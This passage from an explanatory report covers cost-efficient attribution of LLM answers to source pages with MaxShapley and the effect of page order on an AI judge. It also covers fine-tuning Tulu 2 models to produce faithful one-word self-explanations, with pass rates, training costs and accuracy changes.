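For six pages, this can take as few as seven requests, one to split the answer and one for each page. On one set of questions, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values, while KernelSHAP used 15 times as many as MaxShapley for similar agreement with human labels. Judging small points is also more stable than grading whole answers. In Patel and colleagues' example, a model gave average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers with the same meaning.

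However, the method measures how well a page supports the answer and doesn't test whether the page influenced it. Support may be a reasonable basis for paying publishers, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the answer.

A page's position can also affect the score the judging model gives it. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the relevant pages came first than when the order was random. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the pages before each request. A user can score the same answer twice with the pages in different orders to see how much the credits change, then remove the page with the most credit and generate the answer again to test whether that page influenced it.

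### Training a model to explain itself

Someone who can fine-tune a model can use computed attributions to teach it to explain its own answers. Li and colleagues did this with hints in multiple-choice questions, and Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka did it with the words of ordinary texts (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

They used Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with "[REDACTED]" and found the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's label. They then wrote an example explanation that named the word, redacted it or replaced it with a word that favoured another label. They trained each model on about 50,000 of these explanations.

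The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model's one-word explanations of tweet sentiment passed a faithfulness test. An explanation passed if applying it to the tweet changed the label.

| Form | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The training explanations themselves passed only 30.4% of the time in the first two forms, so a pass rate of 25.5% is better than it sounds. Often no single word can change the label, however well the model explains itself. Training on correct labels instead of explanations made little difference or lowered the scores.

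A model trained only to name the decisive word also improved at the other two forms of explanation, redacting and replacing words. The gains carried over less reliably to other tasks. After training on tweets, naming words improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics, but redaction and replacement carried over poorly. Some results got worse even on the task used for training. For example, after training on sentence pairs, the larger model's replacements on that task passed 19.2% of the time, down from 24.3%.

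Preparing the data and training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 29 GPU hours, or $58 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Each new explanation then costs only the tokens the model writes. Doi and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu 2's original training data so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities. Few providers publish their models' training data, so even some open-weight models can't be trained this way.

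Training a model to explain its labels can also change those labels. Doi and colleagues' figures show some large drops in accuracy, although they report no significant drop. The larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to name decisive words. Before using a model trained this way, a company should check how often the model's labels differ from the old version's.
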